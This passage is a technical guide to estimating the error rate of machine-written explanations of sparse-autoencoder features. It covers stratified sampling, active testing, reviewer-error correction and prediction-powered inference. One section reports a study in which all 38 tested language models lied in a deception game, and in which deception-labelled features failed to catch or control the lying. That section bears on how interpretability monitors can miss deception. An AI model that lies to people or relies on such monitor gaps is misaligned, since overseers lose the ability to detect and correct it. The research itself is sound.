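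A sample from one stratum describes only that stratum. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts tested explanations for 30 features of a model that searches medical text. Their averaged predictions of whether a feature would fire were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to, as happens when an explanation is too narrow. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result supports trusting the explanations for those 60 and is little evidence about the rest.

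Error rates can also differ between layers. Liu and colleagues tested their agent's first-draft explanations on 50 features from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B, using texts just outside each explanation. The features did not activate on 94% of these texts in the earliest layer but on only 74% in the latest, which suggests that overly broad explanations were more common there. After the agent revised its explanations, the figures were 96% and 94%. Which strata matter may therefore depend on the explainer.

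Firing rate has less support as a predictor. Among the features that Tian and colleagues could test, its correlation with sensitivity, the share of similar texts on which a feature fires, was −0.06, compared with 0.24 for the machine score. However, their test left out the rarest features, which are worth sampling as a separate stratum because the explainer had so little evidence about them.

A researcher can reasonably suspect short or vague explanations, but length alone may not narrow the choice much, since 73% of the expert labels in McCann's set had three words or fewer. Repetition is a more selective criterion, since the ten most common labels covered 39% of the features. The researcher should still draw features rather than labels, because drawing one of the 235 distinct labels and then one of its features would give each "plural nouns" feature about a hundredth of the chance of a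 feature with a unique label.

Grouping features by all of these variables at once would leave too few reviews in each group. Four variables with three levels each make 81 groups, so a total of 400 reviews would give about five per group. One or two variables are usually enough, and the others can be recorded for later analysis.

### Features someone will rely on

If a monitoring system uses 40 features, a person can review all 40 in about 80 minutes instead of sampling them. The result is more useful to the system's owner than an average over the dictionary, but it cannot be used to estimate that average, because people choose such features for their scores, effects or labels.

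Choosing features by label can greatly change the error rate that reviewers find. Suppose 20 of 100,000 features really respond to deception, and the explainer labels 16 of them correctly. It also gives the label "deception" to one in 2,000 of the other features, or 50. A search for "deception" then returns 66 features, 76% of them mislabelled, and misses the four deception features that have other labels. Yet the 50 false "deception" labels affect only 0.05% of the dictionary. If 2,000 features responded to plural nouns and the explainer made mistakes at the same rates, only 3% of the features labelled "plural nouns" would be mislabelled. Labels for rare concepts are therefore more likely to be wrong, even when the explainer's error rates are the same for every concept.

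*The Secret Agenda* (2025) shows why this matters for safety. All 38 language models tested lied in a game that rewards players for lying about which side they are on. In the Gemma and Llama models with published SAEs, the features with automatic labels about deception seldom fired during the lies, and amplifying or suppressing them did not stop the lying. The labels could still be correct, because a feature might fire on text about deception without firing when a model deceives someone. The study also did not measure the error rate of other labels, so it cannot show that deception labels are worse than average.

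A search for features can start from activations instead of labels. In a second test with 149 prompts about insider trading, *The Secret Agenda* compared feature activity when the model made the trade with activity when it refused. In the smaller Llama model, the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". Searching the labels for "deception" would have missed these features, though they may reflect the subject of the prompts more than the model's decision.

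Searches of this kind produce many false leads. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use an agent that finds features by comparing their activity on different groups of prompts. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps only 0.2 to 4.0% of them. Reviewers should record how each feature was chosen and report searched features separately from the random sample.

### Signals of hidden errors

Researchers can compute some warning signs for every feature without human judgement and use them to choose which features people review. The table separates warning signs that researchers have compared with human ratings from those that are only plausible.

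| Signal | What it may reveal | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Low fuzzing or detection score | Many kinds of error | Correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with ratings of fit |
| Low intruder-detection score | No visible pattern in the examples | Correlation of 0.84 with a person doing the same task |
| Silence on texts that resemble the examples | An unreliable feature or an unnoticed pattern | People confirmed that the texts were similar |
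| Two scorers disagree | Vague wording, or one scorer's mistake | None |
| High detection score but failure on hard negatives | An explanation that is too broad | None |
| Explanation or score changes between draws | Several meanings, or a noisy test | None |
| Weak firing windows do not fit | An explanation true only of strong activations | None |
| Several explanations do equally well | Several meanings | None |

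Even the first three are imperfect guides to whether an explanation is right. The intruder-detection result comes from Paulo and Belrose, who compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a person on 56 features without showing either an explanation. Scores from a faster method, which checks whether a small embedding model places firing windows close together, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the person's scores. Low scores can also be false alarms. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but low machine scores, found that most seemed interpretable, and attributed the low scores mainly to noise.

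Failure on hard negatives is the best supported of the untested signals because it comes close to directly refuting the explanation. If the feature doesn't activate on a window that fits the explanation, a person only has to confirm that the window fits. One such window still doesn't show that the explanation is wrong often enough to matter.

Disagreement between scorers is easy to compute and flags a manageable number of features. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scoring. The models disagreed on whether an explanation passed in 13% of cases for output explanations and in 20% for the link between input and output. It is unknown whether people reject explanations more often when the models disagree.

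Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations from different draws had very similar wording even when their scores varied widely, so comparing the texts will miss many unstable features. A reviewer who wants low-scoring features should also use scores averaged over several draws.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a feature's weak activations resemble its strong ones, without using an explanation of the feature. They showed Llama 3.1 70B five text windows on which the same feature fired, four from one tenth of the activation range and one from another. When four of the windows were among the strongest and one was among the weakest, the model picked the odd one out 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones. A high score on this test for one feature would be a reason to check whether its explanation covers both.

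The last signal in the table comes from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, whose agent keeps several competing explanations of each feature. The agent flags a feature as having several meanings when different explanations do about equally well, as "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did for one feature.

Researchers can test each of these signals by giving reviewers random samples of flagged and unflagged features without saying which are which. If reviewers reject 30 of 100 flagged explanations and 10 of 100 unflagged ones, the signal is useful, and researchers can use the two rates to decide how heavily to sample each group. If the rates are about equal, the signal may still reflect something real, but it doesn't help find explanations that people would reject.

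### Errors among high-scoring explanations

People need to review some high-scoring explanations as well as low-scoring ones, because errors that the explainer and the scorer share get high scores, and these are the errors people are most needed to catch. "The word stop" is a typical case, since neither the explainer's examples nor the scorer's random windows show that it is too broad. Chen's results are another reason to review high-scoring explanations, since a score can also be high because of how the test items were built.

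High-scoring features are also numerous, so even a low error rate among them produces many errors. About 65% of the features that Tian and colleagues tested had a machine score of at least 0.9, and 6% of those had low sensitivity. In a dictionary of 100,000 features with the same proportions, about 3,900 would have both a high score and low sensitivity, although some of these cases would be due to faults in the feature rather than the explanation.

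Using a different model as the scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the intruder test, the scores of the four larger models that Paulo and Belrose compared correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with the person's scores. This is weak evidence that models share some errors, because the person answered only 10 to 20 items per feature while the models answered 100, which made the person's scores noisier.

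People who only repeat the scorer's task will miss the same errors it does. In *C²R* (2026), three people read explanations and predicted activations for 30 features, as the scorer, GPT-5-mini, had done. Its answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between human and machine scores was 0.74. This shows that the model applied the explanations much as people do, but not that the explanations were right, because people who see only random silent windows will also miss that an explanation is too broad. Reviewers of high-scoring features need evidence that the scorer did not have, especially hard negatives and weak activations.

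### How many reviews it takes to find a rare fault

The calculation behind the rule of three applies to features as well. For a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects a share s of the features, the number of random reviews n must satisfy

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

The table rounds n up to a whole number and assumes two minutes per review.

| Share of features with the fault | Reviews needed | Time |
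|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 20% | 14 | 28 minutes |

If a fault affects 0.1% of a dictionary of 100,000 features, reviewers need a random sample of 2,995 features for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 cases. If a signal picks out a stratum of 2,000 features that includes all 100, the fault affects 5% of that stratum, and 59 reviews are enough. A signal that catches only half the cases can also reduce the sample to 59, if it picks out a stratum of 1,000 features with 50 of the cases, but reviewing that stratum could not reveal the other 50.

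Sampling from the stratum reduces the number of reviews needed only if the signal is related to the fault. If it isn't, 59 reviews have only a 6% chance of including a case, the same as in a random sample. Finding no cases could then mean either that the fault is absent or that the researcher sampled the wrong features. Reviewers may also miss the fault. If they notice it four times out of five, the share of features in the stratum where they would detect it falls from 5% to 4%, and the number of reviews needed rises from 59 to 74.

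Targeted samples can reveal only the faults someone thought to look for. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of features, where every fault has a chance to appear in proportion to how common it is.

### Active testing

Stratified sampling gives every feature in a group the same chance of selection. A finer method gives each feature its own chance and updates that chance as reviewers give verdicts. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed this approach in *Active Testing* (2021) to measure a trained model's error when checking its answers takes a lot of work, as human review of feature explanations does. They tested it mainly on image classification and small regression problems, where it estimated the error far more precisely than a random sample of the same size.

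Picking the most suspicious items and averaging the results would overestimate the error rate, as in the last row of the first table. Kossen and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling, which works for features as it does for test windows. Let N be the number of features, M the number of reviews, and qₘ the probability with which the m-th feature was drawn from those not yet reviewed. Let Lₘ be 1 if the reviewer finds its explanation wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

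(1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

If every remaining feature has the same chance of selection, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), the last bracket is zero and every weight is 1. When people review 400 of 100,000 features, the first feature drawn gets a weight of about 0.10 if its chance of selection was ten times the uniform chance, and about 10 if it was a tenth of the uniform chance. The probabilities may depend on earlier verdicts, so reviewers can follow up a pattern of errors without spoiling the estimate. At each draw, every unreviewed feature must have some chance of selection, and somebody must record that chance.

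To set the probabilities, Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict how wrong each item will be, and sample in proportion to that prediction. For yes-or-no verdicts, this finds more errors but does not make the estimate more precise. Let pᵢ be the predicted chance that a reviewer will reject explanation i, and R the average of these chances. If the predictions are well calibrated and the sample is a small part of the dictionary, the variance of one weighted draw is approximately

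(1/N²) Σ pᵢ/qᵢ − R².

The variance per draw is R − R² both for uniform sampling, with qᵢ = 1/N, and for sampling in proportion to pᵢ, with qᵢ = pᵢ/(NR). It is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. In the example with 10,000 flagged features, 400 draws in proportion to pᵢ would find about 86 wrong explanations, with a sampling error of 1.4 points. The same number of draws in proportion to the square root of pᵢ would find about 54, but reduce the sampling error to 1.25 points.

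Very unequal sampling probabilities are risky when the surrogate is wrong. Suppose it gives an explanation a 0.1% chance of being wrong, when the average is 8.5%. Under proportional sampling, that feature has a weight of about 85, so if a reviewer rejects its explanation, the estimate from 400 reviews rises by 21 percentage points. Making a random half of the draws uniform limits the weight to about 2 and the rise to half a percentage point.

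Kossen and colleagues advise choosing a surrogate from a different model family, so that its mistakes differ from those of the model under test. They found that random forests (collections of simple decision trees) can help evaluate neural networks. Here, the surrogate should not be the model that wrote or scored the explanations. It could be a small classifier trained on earlier human verdicts, using the signals in the table above. The classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on expert verdicts was not very accurate, so researchers should expect modest gains at first.

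### What reviewers see and decide

Published studies have asked people different questions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which compare SAE designs, asked raters whether a feature had a clear meaning, and raters could answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". More recent studies give people a machine-written explanation.

| Study | Features reviewed | What people judged |
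|---|---|---|
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 342 at random, from two models | Whether the feature is interpretable |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | 30 random live features per SAE | Whether the feature has a clear explanation |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 5 from each of 81 SAEs | Whether the feature mostly has one meaning |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | 30 of the 60 with the highest scores | Whether the feature fires on a passage, given its explanation |
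| *C²R* | 30 from two kinds of SAE | Whether the feature fires, given its explanation |
| Liu and colleagues | 40, spread over layers and scores | How well the explanations fit and whether the link is plausible |

The first three studies can show that a feature is easy to understand, but not that a particular machine-written explanation of it is right. To validate an explanation, a reviewer needs to see it along with enough evidence to refute it if it is wrong.

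Reviewers should see firing windows from the whole activation range, random silent windows and hard negatives. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* showed raters the 20 strongest examples, and notes that they may have judged features with several meanings to have only one. *Jumping Ahead* used examples from the full range. One way to cover the range is to rank the firing windows by activation and sample from each tenth, which shows what the feature usually does. Another is to sample from equal steps between zero and the highest activation, which gives more room to strong examples. If 90% of activations are below a fifth of the maximum, nine of the ten tenths will come from that bottom fifth, but only two of the ten equal steps will. Using some examples from each method lets the reviewer see both the feature's usual behavior and its strong activations.

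Reviewers should not see a feature's machine score, its stratum or the reason it was selected, since a score of 0.95 makes it easy to overlook a counterexample. The raters for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* saw features in random order and did not know which SAE or layer each feature came from. Reviewers can also write their own short description before reading the machine's, so that its wording does not shape what they notice.

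A rubric written before the first review keeps the standard from drifting. It might offer the verdicts "right", "too broad", "too narrow", "wrong", "no pattern" and "unclear", with a rule for each. For example, an explanation could count as too narrow if it leaves out more than a fifth of the firing windows. "Unclear" needs to be separate from "no pattern" because it means the evidence was insufficient to judge, not that the feature lacks a pattern. A reviewer who has to choose between right and wrong will guess in unclear cases, and nobody will be able to identify those guesses later. If 100 reviews include 12 "wrong" and 8 "unclear" verdicts, the researcher can report that between 12% and 20% of the explanations were wrong.

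A second person should independently review part of the sample, chosen at random from every stratum. Raw agreement can be misleading when most explanations are right. Two reviewers who each accept 95% of explanations at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of their pass-or-fail verdicts, for a kappa of 0.83. When they had to say whether a feature's input and output meanings were equivalent, related or unconnected, they agreed on only 70%, for a kappa of 0.58. The finer categories in a rubric may therefore be less reliable than the overall verdict, and reviewers should practise on features outside the sample until they apply them in the same way.

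Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. To measure this, the researcher can include explanations with known faults, such as one borrowed from a similar feature or one deliberately made too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected for an error rate of about 13% among crowd workers, and experts probably make mistakes too. If reviewers accept 10 of 50 deliberately faulty explanations, they are probably missing real faults as well.

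## Estimating how many unreviewed explanations are wrong

Suppose a researcher has explanations for 100,000 features and sorts them into three strata by machine score. Reviewers then judge the explanations for 600 features, drawn at random within each stratum, and find that 141 are wrong.

| Machine score | Features | Reviewed | Found wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 150 | 75 | 50% | 42–58% |
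| Middle | 50,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 16–25% |
| High | 30,000 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 2–8% |

The reviewers have read the explanations for 0.6% of the features in the dictionary. The researcher can use their verdicts to estimate how many of the remaining explanations are wrong, because she knows each feature's chance of selection.

### The weighted estimate

Write W for a stratum's share of the dictionary, n for the number of reviews in it and p for the share of those reviews that found an error. The estimated error rate for the dictionary is

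Σ Wp = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.212,

or about 21,200 wrong explanations. Dividing 141 by 600 gives 23.5%, which is biased because low-scoring features make up a quarter of the reviews but only a fifth of the dictionary. Doubling the number of reviews in each stratum would not remove this bias.

The standard error is

√(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.000067 + 0.000133 + 0.000023) = 0.0149.

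Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of 18.3% to 24.1%. Strictly, each term should also be multiplied by the unreviewed share of its stratum, but that share is above 99% in every stratum.

A simple random sample of 600 features would have a standard error of √(0.212 × 0.788/600) = 0.0167, for a margin of error of 3.3 points. It would take about 750 randomly chosen features to match the stratified sample's precision, so stratifying saves roughly 150 reviews, or five hours of work.

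Stratified sampling can work even if the machine scores are inaccurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, which covers checking a language model's exam answers in strata based on the model's own confidence. The confidence figures were badly calibrated, but the weighted estimates had almost no bias, because the figures were used only to sort the answers into strata and the estimates came from answers drawn at random within each one.

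A bad split of the reviews between strata can cancel the benefit, though. Most of the answers that Choi and colleagues checked were in one high-confidence stratum. When they split 200 labels equally between strata, the typical error was 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 when they split the labels in proportion to stratum size. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8. In the worked example, the strata are more even and the split hardly matters. A proportional split would give a margin of 3.0 points, and the best possible split, with each stratum's n proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), would give 2.9.

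The interval relies on a normal approximation. Choi and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any sample size:

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / Σ(W²/n)).

For the worked example, this guarantees a margin of 5.6 points at the 95% level, nearly twice as wide. Both margins are valid only if the features were selected at random. If reviewers had picked the 600 features themselves, the verdicts alone would show only that between 141 and 99,541 of the explanations were wrong.

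### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The 21.2% estimates how many explanations reviewers would reject, which is not quite the same as how many are wrong. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of wrong explanations that reviewers reject, and specificity (Sp) is the share of right ones that they accept. If a share π of the explanations is wrong, reviewers will reject a share

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

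Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate becomes (0.212 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 19.1%. Reviewers miss a tenth of the wrong explanations, which lowers the observed error rate by 1.9 percentage points. But they also reject a twentieth of the correct ones, which raises it by 4.0 points because correct explanations are much more common.

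To measure the two rates, the researcher needs explanations known to be right or wrong. A panel could re-examine a random subset of the reviewed features with more time and evidence. Using the deliberately faulty explanations described earlier takes less work, but it measures sensitivity only to the kinds of fault that were planted. A reviewer who always notices an explanation borrowed from another feature may still miss one that is slightly too broad.

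The rates must also describe verdicts on whole explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues found a 13% error rate for single images, and using it here for both kinds of mistake would lower the estimate to 11% without justification. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language models that check other models' work, warns about the same mismatch. Its measured sensitivity was for patterns of error, while the rate to be corrected was for single turns of a conversation.

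Uncertainty about the two rates widens the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the approximation

Var(π) ≈ [Var(p) + π²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and right explanations used to measure the rates.

| Knowledge of the two rates | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
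|---|---|---|
| Exact | 19.1% | 15.6–22.5% |
| Measured on 100 wrong and 100 right explanations | 19.1% | 13.6–24.5% |

In the second row, more than half of the variance comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues' rule for splitting the checks would use about 2.6 right explanations for every wrong one.

The correction can also produce impossible values. For the high-scoring stratum alone, it gives (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −1.2%. Reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of correct explanations would reject seven or eight of 150 correct ones, and these reviewers rejected only six of 150. The sample therefore contains no clear evidence that any high-scoring explanation is wrong. The researcher would learn more from having a second person re-examine the six rejections than from any formula. When adding up the strata, the researcher should keep the negative value, because replacing it with zero would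 raise the total to 19.4%.

Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also magnifies every error in the inputs. The factor is only 1.2 in the worked example, but it would be 3.3 for reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. When Se + Sp − 1 is close to zero, the verdicts are nearly unrelated to the truth, and no correction can make them reliable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a language-model judge for which the value was 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions, with an interval that included zero.

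### Adding machine predictions

So far, the machine scores have only sorted the features. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses machine predictions in the estimate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for cases where predictions are plentiful and trusted measurements are scarce. Let f be a prediction of the reviewer's verdict for each of the N features, and Y the actual verdict (1 for wrong, 0 for right) on the n reviewed ones. The estimate is

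(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y).

The first sum runs over all features and the second over the reviewed ones. The second term estimates the predictions' average error, and subtracting it removes their bias.

Suppose a language-model judge processes all 100,000 explanations, along with hard negatives for each, and flags those it classifies as wrong. If the explanations are divided into strata, the researcher corrects the judge's results within each stratum and then weights the corrected results as before.

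| Machine score | Judge flags, whole stratum | Judge flags, reviewed features | People reject, reviewed features | Excess | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 88 of 150 | 75 of 150 | 8.7 points | 51.3% |
| Middle | 25% | 78 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 6.0 points | 19.0% |
| High | 5% | 8 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 1.3 points | 3.7% |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over the dictionary. It flags 26.0% of the explanations.
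2. Average the excess over the strata, weighted by size. The judge flags 5.1 points too many.
3. Subtract. The corrected estimate is 20.9%.

The judge's bias has gone, but the estimate may not have become more precise. The usual margin for PPI is

1.96 √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The second term vanishes if the judge has read every explanation in the dictionary. What remains is the variance of the disagreements between judge and reviewers, where a purely human estimate has the variance of the verdicts. Suppose the two disagree on 31, 48 and 8 features in the three strata, or 14.5% of the 600. The margin is then still 2.9 points, so the judge's 100,000 verdicts have gained almost nothing. In the high-scoring stratum they do harm, because people found only six errors there but disagreed with the judge eight times.

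A variant called *PPI++* (2023) fixes most of this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

mean of Y + λ (mean of f over all features − mean of f over reviewed features).

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only human verdicts, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. At the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and verdicts. In the worked example, the best values of λ are 0.60, 0.51 and 0.35. They give an estimate of 21.1% with a margin of 2.4 points. Without the predictions, reaching that margin would have taken about 870 reviews.

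A weak scorer helps little, because the variance shrinks only by the factor 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.2 within the strata reduces the variance by 4%, which is equivalent to 25 extra reviews. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%, equivalent to 200 extra reviews. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the gain also requires a minimum number of labels, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same data. If the true correlation is zero, PPI++ does worse than ignoring the predictions. Six wrong explanations are too few to estimate a separate λ for the high-scoring stratum, so sharing one λ across strata would be safer.

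Using the same machine score both to form the strata and to predict which explanations are right adds little. If the prediction is the same for every feature in a stratum, the correction cancels it exactly and leaves the weighted human estimate. PPI therefore helps only if the predictions distinguish right from wrong explanations within a stratum, for example because the judge was given hard negatives that the original scorer wasn't.

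The predictions must also come from a model that was not trained on the verdicts they are compared with. A classifier trained on the 600 reviews would look too accurate on those 600, and the correction would be too small. Researchers can train it on earlier reviews, or split the reviews and use each half to correct a classifier trained on the other half.

Because PPI estimates what reviewers would say, the correction for reviewers' mistakes comes afterwards.

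### Reviewing where the predictions are uncertain

Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed from PPI, also uses the predictions to choose which features people review. As in active testing, each feature i has its own chance of review, πᵢ. Let ξᵢ be 1 if a person reviews the feature and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ].

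Every feature contributes its prediction to the estimate, and a reviewed feature also contributes the prediction's error divided by the feature's chance of review. Suppose an explanation has a predicted 0.2 chance of being wrong and a one in 200 chance of review. If a reviewer finds it wrong, the prediction was 0.8 too low, and the correction is 0.8 × 200 = 160. This correction applies in only one of every 200 draws on average, so the feature's average contribution is 0.2 + 160/200 = 1, which is its true verdict. Averaged over draws, every feature contributes exactly its true verdict, however bad the predictions are. If every feature has the same chance of review, the method reduces to PPI.

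The margin is smallest when a feature's chance of review is proportional to the expected size of its prediction error. For yes-or-no verdicts, Zrnic and Candès approximate that size with 2 min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the explanation is wrong. If the predictions in the worked example are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.04 for the three strata, this rule gives about 283, 283 and 34 reviews. The margin is then 3.3 points, no better than for a simple random sample, because each of the 34 reviews in the high-scoring stratum represents almost 900 features. An equal mix of this rule and uniform sampling brings the margin back to 2.9 points. Zrnic and Candès use this mix by default when they update the predictor during data collection.

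Active sampling can beat the three strata only if the predictor can identify the doubtful features within a stratum. On data from surveys, a census and protein research, Zrnic and Candès saved up to about 80% of the labels that an estimate without machine learning would need. The uncertainty estimates in those cases helped predict where the models were wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example of a model trained on little data that had poor uncertainty estimates. A first round of feature reviews is likely to have the same problem.

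### Results with language-model judges

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers applied these corrections to language models that grade other models' answers. None of these studies covers feature explanations, and no one seems to have published work that uses PPI or active inference to estimate how many explanations in a dictionary are wrong. Their results still give some idea of what to expect for explanations.

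Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and asked whether using human labels to calibrate a judge takes fewer labels than having people check the answers directly. Calibrating the judge with the Rogan-Gladen formula took fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models, even on favourable assumptions. On a second exam, which included images, it took fewer for none of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking.

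Like agreement between reviewers, a judge's accuracy of 84% means little when most answers are right. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 80.5% accurate.

Lee and colleagues also found no advantage over human-only evaluation for any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did have an advantage on an easier benchmark. People's preferences are hard to predict even for later models. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes in 68% of 39,716 comparisons, and the researchers used a filter to keep only the comparisons where it was likely to agree with the human vote.

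PPI makes better use of a mediocre judge than the Rogan-Gladen formula does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the formula in large samples. It also proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. In the worked example, the Rogan-Gladen formula would need about 1.5 times as many human verdicts as a simple random sample, while PPI++ needs fewer than a simple random sample.

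### What breaks the estimate

Near-duplicate features do no harm if the researcher draws features one at a time and wants a figure for this dictionary. The trouble starts when reviewers take whole families of similar features, perhaps because reading neighbours together is faster. If a sample consists of families of m features whose verdicts have a correlation of r, n reviews are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

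independent ones. With 60 families of ten and a correlation of 0.8, 600 reviews are worth 73, and the margin of a random sample grows from 3.3 to 9.4 points.

One remedy is to resample whole families when computing the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for reviews of scientific papers. It repeatedly draws 82 papers with replacement, keeping all the items from each paper together, and redraws the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the classifier's accuracy. Duplicates also matter if the claim is about distinct patterns rather than features, because one mistaken explanation repeated over 1,000 similar features counts 1,000 times in the average.

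Choosing strata after seeing the verdicts can hide errors. Suppose all six wrong explanations in the high-scoring stratum have scores below 0.93, and 90 of the 150 reviewed features score above that. A researcher who moves the boundary to 0.93 can report no errors in 90 reviews. By the rule of three, the error rate above the boundary would be at most about 3%, but the rule doesn't apply when someone has chosen the boundary to exclude the errors. The researcher should fix the strata before the first review or test the new boundary on unreviewed features.

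Stopping as soon as the interval looks good is a similar mistake, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size was set in advance. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed intervals that stay valid whenever the reviewer stops. Like active testing, their method can also adapt the sampling to earlier verdicts. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same guarantee. The experts spent most of their time on groups of records where the labels were still uncertain.

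Selecting the best-scoring features and reporting the same scores exaggerates their quality, because some of them scored well by luck. If repeated scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, half of the selected features' apparent advantage is noise. In a dictionary with an average detection score of 0.74, features selected for an average of 0.90 should score about 0.82 on new windows. The 4% error rate for the high-scoring stratum doesn't have this problem, because it comes from human verdicts on a random sample of the stratum. That rate applies to the stratum as a whole, not to any group later picked from it.

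The estimate covers only the kind of text that reviewers saw. A feature may respond to different things in prose and in code, so reviewers might reach different verdicts on a new corpus.

Retraining the dictionary replaces the set of features from which the sample was drawn. McCann cites two studies in which nominally identical training runs produced different sets of features, so reviewers can't assume that an old verdict applies to a new feature with the same label. If the new dictionary had 40,000 low-scoring, 40,000 middle and 20,000 high-scoring features, applying the old error rates would give an estimate that 28.8% of its explanations are wrong. That estimate assumes that a given score means the same in both dictionaries, which only new reviews can test.

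The reviewers' measured sensitivity and specificity are easier to reuse. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the true error rate changes, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while PPI with old labels becomes biased. But sensitivity and specificity may change too. Suppose 19.1% of the explanations are wrong in both dictionaries, but the second is harder to judge, so sensitivity falls to 0.80 and specificity to 0.90. Reviewers would reject 23.3% of its explanations, and correcting with the old rates would give 21.6%, making the second dictionary's error rate look 2.5 points higher than the first's when the two are equal. Fiedler found a worse case with language-model judges, in which using the same rates for two models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

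Comparisons between two estimates need wide margins of error even when both estimates are corrected. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced the difference between two versions of a system from 11 points to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20.

### The average and the single feature

The interval of 18.3% to 24.1% applies to the average over 100,000 explanations, not to any one of them. Similarly, the 4% for the high-scoring stratum is the chance that a random draw from it is wrong, and doesn't show whether a particular unread explanation is right. Someone who builds a monitor on 40 features from that stratum can expect one or two wrong explanations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is about 20%.

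Review reduces the uncertainty about an explanation but doesn't eliminate it. With the sensitivity and specificity above, about 2.4% of the explanations that reviewers accept are wrong, and about 19% of those they reject are right. A second review of the rejected explanations would therefore recover many good ones.

An average also treats all errors alike. In the Kenyan data of Lin and colleagues, the wrong labels raised a measure of biodiversity from 4.94 to 8.16, because confusing cattle with lions affects that measure much more than confusing two common antelopes would. The harm from a wrong feature explanation likewise depends on how people use the explanation, so researchers should report each kind of error separately when reviewers have recorded them.

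### A template for the report

A reader should be able to recompute the estimate from the published figures. The second column fills in the template for the worked example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 explanations; name the model, layer, dictionary version and explainer, and say whether dead features count |
| Evidence | Corpus and kinds of window shown to reviewers |
| Definition of "wrong" | Rubric, and how "unclear" verdicts count (none here) |
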